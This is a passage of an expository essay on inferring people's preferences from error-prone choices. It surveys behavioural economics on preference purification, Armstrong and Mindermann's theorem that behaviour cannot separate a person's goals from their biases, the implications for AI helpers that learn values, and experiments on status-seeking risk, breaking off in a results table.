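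Suppose the observer assumes that all of Alice's errors are random, as in the Boltzmann rule. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the observer sets β at 3 and thinks the paper is equally likely to be worth nothing to Alice or much more than the effort.

- If it is worth nothing, working would cost her a whole unit, so she waits with a probability of 95 percent each day. The probability that she waits six days in a row is 75 percent.
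- If it is worth a lot, waiting one more day costs her almost nothing, since the rule values each action as if she will choose well afterwards. She is about equally likely to work or wait, and the probability that she waits six days in a row is less than 2 percent.

After six days, the observer is therefore about 98 percent sure that Alice doesn't care about the paper. Steinhardt and Evans's observer, who must also estimate how random her choices are, becomes very confident of this too. When Alice finishes on the ninth day, this observer's estimate of the reward jumps back almost to its starting value. The only remaining explanation is that she chooses more or less at random, so the observer has learned almost nothing about what she wants from watching her for nine days.

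Steinhardt and Evans compare this with an observer who also considers that Alice may discount hyperbolically, which means that she gives too much weight to the near future. In a common version, an effort or reward *D* days away counts for 1/(1 + *D*) of its full size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each day of delay takes 0.1 units off the reward, which arrives on day ten. Thirty days before the task begins, Alice would plan to work on day one. Putting it off to day two would make the effort feel 0.001 units lighter, but the lost reward would feel more than twice as large. On day one, however, waiting until tomorrow saves her 0.5 units of felt effort and takes only 0.01 units off the felt reward. She waits, and she makes nearly the same comparison every day until the last day she can work.

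Alice's delay is a failure by her own standards because it goes against her plan. Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate per day would not change their mind, because bringing both days closer would increase the weight they gave to the downside and the reward in the same proportion. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. That observer does better only because someone thought to include this particular error in the behavioural model.

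False beliefs cause similar trouble, as with the person who walked to a closed café and seemed to want a walk. Telling the person when the café closes can help show what they wanted. Someone who wanted a drink will go earlier or somewhere else, while someone who wanted a walk will set off as before. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a program that infers a person's goals from what they type. The person keeps forgetting their passwords, and because the program doesn't allow for forgetting, it infers that they enjoy resetting them.

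### Working out what people would choose without error

Observers who can identify someone's mistakes can try to work out what that person would have chosen without making them. Infante and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling this *preference purification*. They find it in the work of many behavioural economists, including Kőszegi and Rabin.

The most famous advocates of this view are Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue that governments and businesses should "nudge" people towards better choices without removing any options. For example, customers in a cafeteria tend to choose whichever food is most prominent, and the manager has to put something at the front. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They suggest that a bad decision is one that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited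 cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues propose a more detailed method, using the example of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about medical risks. The doctor fits prospect theory to those answers to estimate how much the patient values each state of health and how the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses. The doctor then uses the estimated values to choose a treatment, after correcting for the distortion and exaggeration. If the patient answered as if a 1 percent risk were 5 percent, the doctor uses 1 percent.

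Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel start with a person's choices and discard those made when the person could not attend to the options or process the information properly. If the remaining choices still vary with the setting, Bernheim and Rangel leave the person's preference undecided.

### The rational agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues object that preference purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, and the shell causes the errors. They don't think behavioural economists literally believe this, but they argue that purification works only if error-free reasoning would give each person a settled preference, and that nobody has explained how it would.

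"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an imaginary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. It also describes SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory, but is otherwise just like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake and fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy them. Those facts may not settle how much health he should give up for more enjoyment. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, so his choices could change with the display just as Joe's do.

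*Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (Sugden, 2015) discusses an experiment in which workers chose snacks to eat a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Hunger seems to draw people's attention to how filling a snack is. Sugden argues that an observer can't call the afternoon choice a mistake without knowing how much attention each feature deserves. Even if every feature deserved equal attention, the observer would have to decide whether health and slimness are two features or one.

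The doctor's method has a related weakness. People who answer Allais's questions know the probabilities, because the questions state them. If asked how likely a 1 percent outcome was, they would presumably say 1 percent. They choose as if they had a false belief, but that doesn't mean they have one. The woman who bets on coins is more likely to be making a real mistake, since she would probably say that tails was due.

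Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of the doctor's method. The doctor has to decide somehow, and may adjust the patient's answers to fit a convenient theory, as long as nobody claims that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along.

This objection has little force when people overpay for identical energy or pick a pair of gambles that is $10 worse, because the observer only needs to know that people prefer more money to call these choices mistakes. It is much stronger when someone has to trade one good thing against another. A blog post from the London School of Economics (LSE) makes a similar distinction. It argues that people's basic desires are often vague and allow several acceptable trade-offs, so an observer should not treat inconsistent choices as mistakes without a specific reason, such as a false belief.

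### Replies to the objection

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the claims that purification lacks a psychological basis, that there is too little evidence for it, and that policies should simply make choosing easier. He argues that an observer can sometimes tell what someone prefers without assuming an inner agent. For example, if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, he prefers fruit.

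Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that regret also depends on the setting. Joe regrets eating the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror. But if he had brought too little money for cake and had to eat cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that too. The observer still has to decide which regret reflects what Joe wants.

Regret is stronger evidence that people failed by their own standards when they would not have regretted the other choice too. Alice may regret leaving her paper until the last day, but she probably would not have regretted finishing it early. An observer could test this by asking people how they feel after each choice, not only after the one that looks foolish.

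Other replies try to define purified preferences without describing any process of perfect reasoning. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defines them as the preferences a person would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences were changed as little as possible to make them consistent. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit and still intends to choose cake, his attitudes conflict. He could resolve the conflict by intending to choose fruit instead or by giving up on staying healthy, and Beck admits that several such changes may be equally small. Beck suggests treating purified preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, which observers can combine with whatever else they know about people's welfare.

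*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* suggests relying on choices that fit a plan based on the person's stable values. This could help with Joe if he has such a plan, but the article accepts that many choices don't involve one.

Both approaches work only if something about the person stays fixed while the setting changes. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) argues that this is plausible for small changes, such as moving the cake, but not for large ones, such as a major climate policy, which may change people's values as well as their choices. It proposes accepting that preferences may identify only a range of good outcomes, and using other evidence about welfare to choose within it.

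In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) argues that an observer can check whether preferences are well informed and reasonably consistent without knowing how they were formed. His example is Bernheim and Rangel's approach, in which one option is clearly better for someone if they never choose the other when both are available. If their choices vary with the setting, the observer should leave the matter open unless one of the choices is a demonstrable mistake. A mistake requires, among other things, that the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information they had. On this test, the coin bettor is mistaken if she knows the coin is fair, while Joe's preference between cake and fruit may remain undecided.

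The two sides are now closer on particular cases than their language suggests. Critics accept that some choices are mistakes, and defenders such as Fumagalli accept that some preferences are indeterminate. They still disagree about how many choices fall between these, and about who should decide. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to infer what is good for people from such choices, and argue that researchers should openly state the values behind their judgements. In one of their examples, a voter is unknowingly swayed by how often a candidate appears on social media. An economist may consider this irrelevant to the choice, but the voter may disagree.

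## The view that choices alone cannot tell a mistake from a different want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no observer can identify a mistake without making a value judgement. They prove that a person's behaviour fits any objective, even if the observer knows everything the person would ever do. They also argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not solve the problem.

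### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. All of the person's skill and biases are in the planner. When Alice puts off her paper, for example, the value of finishing is part of her reward function, and her habit of overweighting the near future is part of her planner.

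The observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every choice. The observer then looks for a *compatible* pair, meaning one that produces this policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. So an observer who knows only what someone does cannot rule out any reward function.

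Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Here is how each would explain the young man who turned down a steady job for a risky venture:

| Planner | Reward function | Why he takes the venture |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and would take it whatever he wanted |
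| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does, and always picks the worst option |

The trick in the last row also works on sensible explanations. The reversed planner −*p* treats every reward function as if its signs were flipped, so (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. If the young man wants status and is good at getting it, his behaviour also fits dreading status and being extremely bad at avoiding it.

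Researchers on inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, so uncertainty about the scale of the rewards is harmless. The same behaviour may also be best under two different reward functions in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfect chooser in enough other environments. The ambiguity here comes from not knowing how well the person chooses, and watching them in more environments may not remove it.

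In the Bayesian calculation from the first section, seeing the young man pick the venture made the observer 95 percent sure that he wanted status. If the observer also allows a 10 percent chance that the man is just as reliable at picking the worse option, one choice raises the probability of status only to 86 percent. More choices of the same kind push it towards 90 percent but never past it, because a man who wants income and reliably picks the worse option would make the same choices. If the observer allows a 50 percent chance instead of 10, the probability of status stays at 50 percent no matter how many choices he sees.

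*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a general version of this point. Suppose two worlds would produce the same records of a person, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any method that uses only the records has the same chance of recommending a given action in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more. More records of the same kind don't help, but reliable statements from the person, experiments or justified assumptions can.

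### How badly a helper could go wrong

A helper who picks the wrong reward function may do the person little good. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the loss by *regret*, the total reward the helper could have obtained for the person minus the total actually obtained.

They borrow a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied a robot that receives a possibly false reward signal. The robot may see a high reward for standing in the shower and a lower one for baking cakes, and cannot tell which of the two signals is corrupt. For a helper who knows nothing about the person's reward function, the theorem becomes

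$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Here π is the helper's policy, and the left side is π's regret under whichever reward function makes that regret largest. The right side is half the largest regret any policy π′ could have.

The reason is again that the reward function's sign could be flipped. Take the reward function under which the best and worst policies differ most in what they earn, and suppose they earn 10 and −10. The largest possible regret is then 20. A helper whose policy earns 4 has a regret of 6. If the person's real reward function is the exact opposite, the same policy earns −4 when 10 was possible, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so at least one must be 10 or more.

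Half the maximum regret may mean only that the helper missed a chance to do good. In the example, a helper that does nothing earns 0 and has a regret of 10 under either reward function. The theorem also gives full weight to reward functions that nobody would take seriously. It proves that a helper needs assumptions, but it doesn't imply that a helper with sensible assumptions will do badly.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the truth

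The degenerate explanations are absurd but not complicated, so we cannot rule them out by preferring simple theories, as scientists routinely do with other absurd alternatives.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A program for a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, to produce the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are barely more complicated than the policy, because a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce each of them, such as "reward whatever the policy does" and "take the action with the highest reward".

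Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the young man's policy is a million bits long and each addition takes 50 bits. Then no compatible pair takes fewer than 999,950 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,050, which is within 100 bits of the simplest possible explanation. Flipping both signs also takes few bits, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally complex.

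These lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" produces the true pair and all other pairs need enormous programs, and in that language Occam's razor would work perfectly. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations like running a planner or flipping signs add at most a small number of bits, *c*. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on intuition for the size of *c*. They therefore call their main statements semi-formal, though the proofs are exact once a reader accepts a language and a value of *c*.

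Other measures of simplicity have similar trouble. One counts running time as well as length, but the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Another requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but an explanation can meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and a different one in the rest.

A more promising idea is to require the goal to be much simpler than the behaviour that serves it. The aim of winning at chess can be written down in a few lines, while good play is very complicated. The goal "do whatever he does" fails this test because it is as complicated as the behaviour. But using this test means looking for a goal that the person pursues well, which assumes the competence the observer was unsure about.

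### How strong is the argument about simplicity?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are simple, but only conjecture that the true pair is more complicated. The conjecture is hard to prove because they define a reasonable explanation as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. Nobody has managed to write those judgements down as a formula, and doing so would probably solve the whole problem.

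Several observations suggest that an account of a person's wants and errors contains information that isn't in the person's behaviour. A full account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The account also depends on who gives it. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, the participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

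One critic replied that this doesn't make the true pair more complicated than the degenerate ones. If the young man really does plan for goals, the shortest program that reproduces his behaviour may work by computing plans from goals. Each degenerate pair would then contain the true pair, plus a few extra instructions to disguise it. The critic also thought the same argument would count against using Occam's razor in physics, where it seems to work well enough. "The laws of nature are that exactly these events happen" is a degenerate theory of physics, and it is barely more complicated than the simplest true one.

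In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. People use physics to make predictions, and this theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so nobody needs to choose between them. But a helper uses preferences to decide what to do for someone, and two explanations of that person's choices can call for opposite actions even when their predictions are identical.

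Economists use preferences in the same way. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car buyers want and then simulated combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol. The simulation predicted that car tax revenue would rise, carbon dioxide emissions would fall and most citizens would be better off. If an economist flipped the signs of both the buyers' wants and their planning, the predictions about sales, revenue and pollution would stay the same, but the economist would conclude that the reform made most people worse off.

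The critic's other point is harder to answer, and the proofs leave it open. Small differences in length do count. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a pair five bits longer would be 32 times less likely. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the true pair is the shorter one. Even if the critic is right, simplicity gives little reason to think that the young man seeks status rather than dreads it, because "pick the best" and "pick the worst" take equally long to write.

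Reviewers had similar doubts about *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), according to the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted it. One reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret theorem, and thought the argument about simplicity was the real contribution. In the submitted version, that argument assumed that the true pair is complex even for someone who already knows the policy, and the reviewer found too little support for this. The reviewer also wanted an upper limit on the constant that serves as *c*, because a large constant makes the result weak. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply resolved the concern about complexity, and the reviewer raised the paper's score. The later version still relies on intuition about the size of the constant.

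Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any humans, and that existing methods perform well enough without a guarantee of finding the true reward. Experiments could show how often the ambiguity matters in practice, which the theorems don't address, but they couldn't refute the theorems.

### A poor man who gambles

The threshold model gives a more realistic example of two explanations that fit the same choices. In the earlier example, the young man turned down a job paying 30 to pursue a risky venture, and the older man refused a favourable bet. Such men may want to earn at least 50 and choose perfectly, or they may want as much income as possible but be biased towards risk when they earn less than 50 and against it when they earn more.

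An observer can separate these two explanations by offering a man who earns less than 50 a new choice between a steady job paying 55 and a venture that pays 150 with probability 0.3 and 5 otherwise. He should take the job if he wants to pass the threshold, since the job guarantees it, but he will take the venture if he loves risk strongly enough.

| Explanation | Job at 30 or venture | Older man's bet | Job at 55 or venture |
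|---|---|---|---|
| Wants income, loves risk below 50 and avoids it above | Venture | Refuses | Venture |
| Wants to reach 50, no bias | Venture | Refuses | Job |
| Wants income, but always picks the best chance of reaching 50 | Venture | Refuses | Job |
| Wants to stay below 50, but always picks what is worst for him | Venture | Refuses | Job |

If he takes the job, the observer can rule out the first explanation. His choices can't distinguish the other three, because they all predict the same choice from any set of options. The fourth explanation is silly, but the third is plausible because people do fix on round numbers and forget what they wanted the money for.

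The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the man. An adviser who thinks he wants to reach 50 will help him look for a good venture. One who thinks he wants income and has become fixated on 50 will explain that the job at 30 pays more on average. The adviser could ask the man, or see whether he changes his mind after hearing the explanation. Most people would count his answer as good evidence, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework it is one more piece of behaviour, and treating it as a sincere report requires an assumption about how people's words relate to their wants.

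### The chocolate auction

Armstrong uses an invented chocolate auction to show how several ordinary explanations can fit the same bids. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. One bidder values a bar of their favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before naming the kind for sale, the auctioneer reads out a random number, either 60 or 0. The auctioneer then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour".

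The bidder offers €50 for milk chocolate after hearing the number 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, the bids are €40 and €20. The natural explanation is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate, and that hearing 60 raises each bid by €10 and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring* and consider it a bias.

But perhaps the bidder enjoys naming prices close to a number they have just heard, and the enjoyment is worth €10 to them. This bidder would bid the same amounts without making any mistake.

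The auctioneer's words allow another possibility. Suppose the bidder really prefers dark chocolate, but the pleasant sound of "sweet" adds €10 to any bid and the unpleasant sound of "sour" takes €10 off. Before the number has its effect, this bidder offers €40 for the milk chocolate they value at €30, and €30 for the dark chocolate they value at €40. Altogether, four explanations fit:

| Favourite | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
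|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Enjoyment | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Bias |

A friend who trusted the bids when buying the bidder a present would get it wrong in half of these cases. If the words can also change how much the bidder enjoys the chocolate, there are six explanations, and choosing among them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't contain.

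The auctioneer could run more tests, such as describing the dark chocolate as "full-bodied" or letting the bidder choose whether to hear the number. A bidder who knows about the bias would rather not hear it, while one who enjoys the game would want to hear it. These are good tests, but they rely on further assumptions, such as that "full-bodied" is a pleasant word and that people avoid a number because it misleads them. If the bidder declines to hear the number, the rival explanation can still fit if we assume that the bidder also enjoys silence.

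That looks like a desperate attempt to save the explanation, and most researchers would drop it. Armstrong thinks it looks desperate only because people already assume a great deal about one another, for example that they want money and are fairly good at getting it. He expects that across enough situations, "this person is perfectly rational" would be a simpler explanation than the true mixture of wants and biases. This depends on the part of the argument that Armstrong and Mindermann left as a conjecture.

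### The easy goal inference problem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano posed a similar problem informally. Given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thought it was still wide open.

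With such a table, a program could imitate the person perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it has to separate the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour. Researchers normally judge a model by how accurately it predicts, but here every candidate predicts perfectly, so accuracy can't be used to decide what to keep and what to correct. Christiano suspected that writing down all the ways people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

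He accepted that simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks where people choose fairly well, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warned that a principled answer might be the wrong one. If anyone found what the human brain is optimising, he thought it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what he was looking for.

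One response is to assume that people get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Suppose someone will lose a foot unless they can say whether the billionth digit of pi is even, and they guess wrong. An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly must conclude that this person wanted to lose the foot. If the observer knows that people can't calculate the digit in their heads, they will instead look at simpler choices, in which people reliably avoid losing a foot. Assuming that difficulty causes mistakes explains failures of calculation well, but it doesn't explain why Alice didn't start her paper when she could easily see that she should.

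### Do people already share the assumptions?

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share normative assumptions that don't come from observation alone.

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three things that could lower the price someone will pay for chocolate:

- They have just heard a low number. Almost everyone calls this a bias.
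- The seller is rude. Armstrong expects people to disagree, since the chocolate is no worse but manners matter when people deal with each other.
- The chocolate tastes disgusting. Almost everyone calls this a preference.

In each case, one detail changes and the price falls, so the choices show the same pattern. People tell the cases apart using what they already believe about numbers, manners and taste.

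Comments on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* give a starker example. Someone drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it, so a helper might try to help them drink less. Someone else has never tried heroin but would probably behave as if they wanted more after trying it. A helper could treat avoiding heroin as a mistake, just as it treated drinking coffee as one. Hardly anyone would accept this, and a helper can use that agreement as evidence.

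However, agreement doesn't prove that a judgement is correct. Agreement is also strong for irrelevant numbers and overpriced energy but weak for Joe's choice between cake and fruit and for Allais's gambles, which are the kind of cases where an observer most needs guidance. A helper that relies on shared judgements will therefore do best where the mistakes are already uncontroversial.

### Would a few examples be enough?

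If people share assumptions, they may be able to teach a program those assumptions by example. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful case and a gloomy one. In the hopeful case, people label a few choices as biases or preferences, and the program learns the general distinction. It can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain far more information about what people want than anyone could label by hand.

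Without those first labels, the program might treat all this writing as more behaviour to predict. Armstrong quotes a line from Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn about preferences from it, a reader must judge whether Herodotus meant it and whether his experience still applies. That requires already knowing something about how people's words relate to their wants.

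In the pessimistic case, wants and biases don't form two natural groups. Anchoring works much like a taste and has little in common with racial bias or with hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one saw it coming. The brain also reuses its parts, so that moral ideas about purity, for instance, draw on disgust. A program that learned from a few examples of wants and biases would then sort new cases wrongly, and people would have to keep correcting it. Making the program more intelligent wouldn't help, because the examples wouldn't determine what it is supposed to learn.

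Researchers have tried learning from labels in simpler settings. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a program on behaviour paired with the reward functions that produced it, without specifying how rewards lead to behaviour. They prove that with enough data, and under standard assumptions, this method does as well as any could. The program came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred goals from very bad demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

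This is encouraging because the program didn't need a list of biases. But the proof requires the behaviour the program sees in use to come from the same source as the behaviour it was trained on. Researchers can tell people what to aim for in a game and record how they fail. They can't assign the young man his aim in life, so they would have to hope that people make the same kinds of mistakes in choosing careers as they do in games. If they trained the program on career choices instead, the labels would have to come from somebody's opinion about what people want.

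Stronger assumptions about the planner can replace some of the labels. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning to choose well. A learner whose results approach the best possible may never show how they rank the inferior options, so the observer needs to know more about how they choose. If the learner follows the Boltzmann rule, the observer can recover the reward function with a known margin of error. The paper concedes that people don't fit this assumption, because following the rule exactly requires a perfect estimate of every option's value.

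In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to act more impatiently than they say they want to, and racial bias can affect someone's actions even if they don't approve of it. If wants stay the same while biases differ between actions and approval, the differences point to the biases. Martin expected this to reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero. The comparison can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval alike. Joe's regrets depended on his circumstances as much as his choices did, so his approval might be no steadier than his choices.

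### Looking inside the head

The theorems concern behaviour, so facts about how the brain produces behaviour might help distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. A woman holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they show their cards.

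Perhaps she wants Bob's money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and she has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

If she were a computer program, we could read the code to find out what she wants, even if two different versions of it led to the same action. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half.

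In practice, an observer could learn a lot by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but add that people who read others this way are already using many normative assumptions. Reading the code helps only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain are not labeled.

Armstrong later sketched how such knowledge might distinguish a bias from a preference. Suppose one part of the brain builds a description of the chocolate and sends it to another part, which works out what the chocolate is worth. If the description includes nuts and they change the valuation, liking nuts is a preference. If a number heard earlier changes the valuation without being in the description, its influence is a bias. Another creature could make identical choices with the number in its description and the nuts left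 out, and in that creature the number's influence would be a preference and the nuts' influence a bias.

Neuroscientists could in principle discover how people are wired, which makes this proposal easier to test than one based on choices alone. They would still need Armstrong's rule that only what passes through the description counts as a preference. The rule gives the answers most people expect in the cases of the nuts and the numbers. In the case of the rude seller, the answer would depend on whether the buyer's brain includes the seller's manners in its description of the chocolate. People who think manners should count might not accept that the way the brain sorts information should decide this.

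## Whether status and mating motives explain the choices

Despite Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs, an observer who accepts some ordinary assumptions, such as that people understand their options, can still ask the narrower question of whether a wish for status or a partner explains odd choices better than error does. Researchers should state in advance what the motive will make people do. If the motive is the cause, the effect should disappear when the choice no longer bears on it. Error would also have to lead to different behaviour, or the result couldn't support one explanation over the other.

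### Relative income

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while other people earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world. An observer who assumes that people want income would have to call that a $50,000 mistake. Respondents cared much less about whether they had more vacation than other people, so they weren't just picking whichever world put them first.

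A survey of a random sample of Swedes, *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others* (2007), found a similar split. People cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not about how their leisure or car safety compared. That makes sense if cars bring status, because neighbours notice a car more easily than its safety features. But people were answering questions about imaginary worlds, and they may give up less when the money is real.

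The Dutch Postcode Lottery provides evidence from real purchases. Each week it picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the ticket holders who live there. Their neighbours without tickets get nothing. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) found in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* that people without tickets spent more on cars if they lived next door to winners. Most winners exchanged the BMW for cash, though they spent more on cars and other durable goods.

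Because the winning postcode was random, the neighbours' spending is unlikely to reflect earlier differences between streets. The study is good evidence that one household's luck changes what its neighbours buy, but weaker evidence of why. They may have wanted to keep up, learned about a good car from the winners, or bought a winner's old car.

Relative pay may also affect how well people work. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes performed worse as their salaries fell further below the average. But the salaries weren't randomly assigned, so poor performance could explain part of the low pay.

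### Taking a risk to earn more than coworkers

None of this shows that people gamble for status, as the young man with the risky venture might be doing. Hill and Buss (2010) tested whether people do so in *Risk and relative social rank*, using 13 imaginary choices. A control group of 95 students saw only their own payoffs. One choice was between $2,400 for sure and a gamble that paid $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and otherwise nothing. People usually take the sure $2,400, although the gamble is worth $9 more on average.

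Another 239 students answered versions of these questions that mentioned other people. A sure salary of $2,400 a month now came with coworkers who earned $3,000, and the gamble came with coworkers who earned $1,000.

| Type of question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining money (10 questions) | More gambling | Clear increase in 8; in one, from 34% to 70% |
| Losing money (2 questions) | No change | No clear change |
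| Winning a vacation (1 question) | No change | Increase from 13% to 29% |

Hill and Buss used the vacation question to test whether the effect disappears when less is at stake. They expected no change because a vacation does less than money to help someone compete, but the share who chose the gamble more than doubled.

This failure makes it harder to dismiss another explanation that Hill and Buss raise. Someone who sees coworkers earning $3,000 may experience $2,400 as a loss and gamble to avoid it, as prospect theory predicts. Hill and Buss reply that most students still chose the safe vacation. But more of them gambled than in the control group, as we would expect if they were trying to avoid a loss.

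Another problem with the questions is that the gamble came with poorer coworkers, rather than a chance to overtake the same ones. Anyone who disliked earning less than colleagues therefore had a reason to pick it despite the risk, which in the salary example was only a 1 percent chance of getting nothing. A better question would fix the coworkers' pay at $2,450 whatever the student chose, so that the sure salary left the student behind and only winning the gamble put them ahead. As it stands, the experiment supports Solnick and Hemenway's finding about relative income more than it supports a claim about risk.

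### Being watched by equals

Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2008), in *Relative status regulates risky decision making about resources in men*, kept the gamble the same and changed who was supposedly watching. They compared two theories that predict different behaviour:

- If a man gambles to reach some level of status, as in the threshold model, he should take risks in front of men who rank equal to him or above him, because he has not yet got ahead of them.
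- Dominance theory comes from the study of animal conflicts. A much weaker animal does best to give way and a much stronger one has no need to fight, but animals of similar rank have something to contest. On this theory, a man should take more risks only in front of his equals.

The first experiment involved 94 students at Franklin & Marshall College, of whom 42 were men. The experimenters told the students that people of their own sex at another college would watch them on video and evaluate their decisions, though nobody actually filmed them. The other college was Princeton (which the students ranked above their own), Swarthmore (equal to their own) or Gettysburg (below their own).

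The students imagined that they had put $60 into a company that went bankrupt. They could recover $20 for sure or take a one-third chance of recovering all $60. The second experiment repeated this at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with observers supposedly from Harvard, another University of California campus or a local community college. This is how many students gambled:

| Status of the observers | Men, first experiment | Men, second experiment | Women, first experiment | Women, second experiment | Women, follow-up |
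|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 43% | 24% | 35% | 45% | 31% |
| Equal | 79% | 64% | 29% | 10% | 27% |
| Lower | 29% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 31% |

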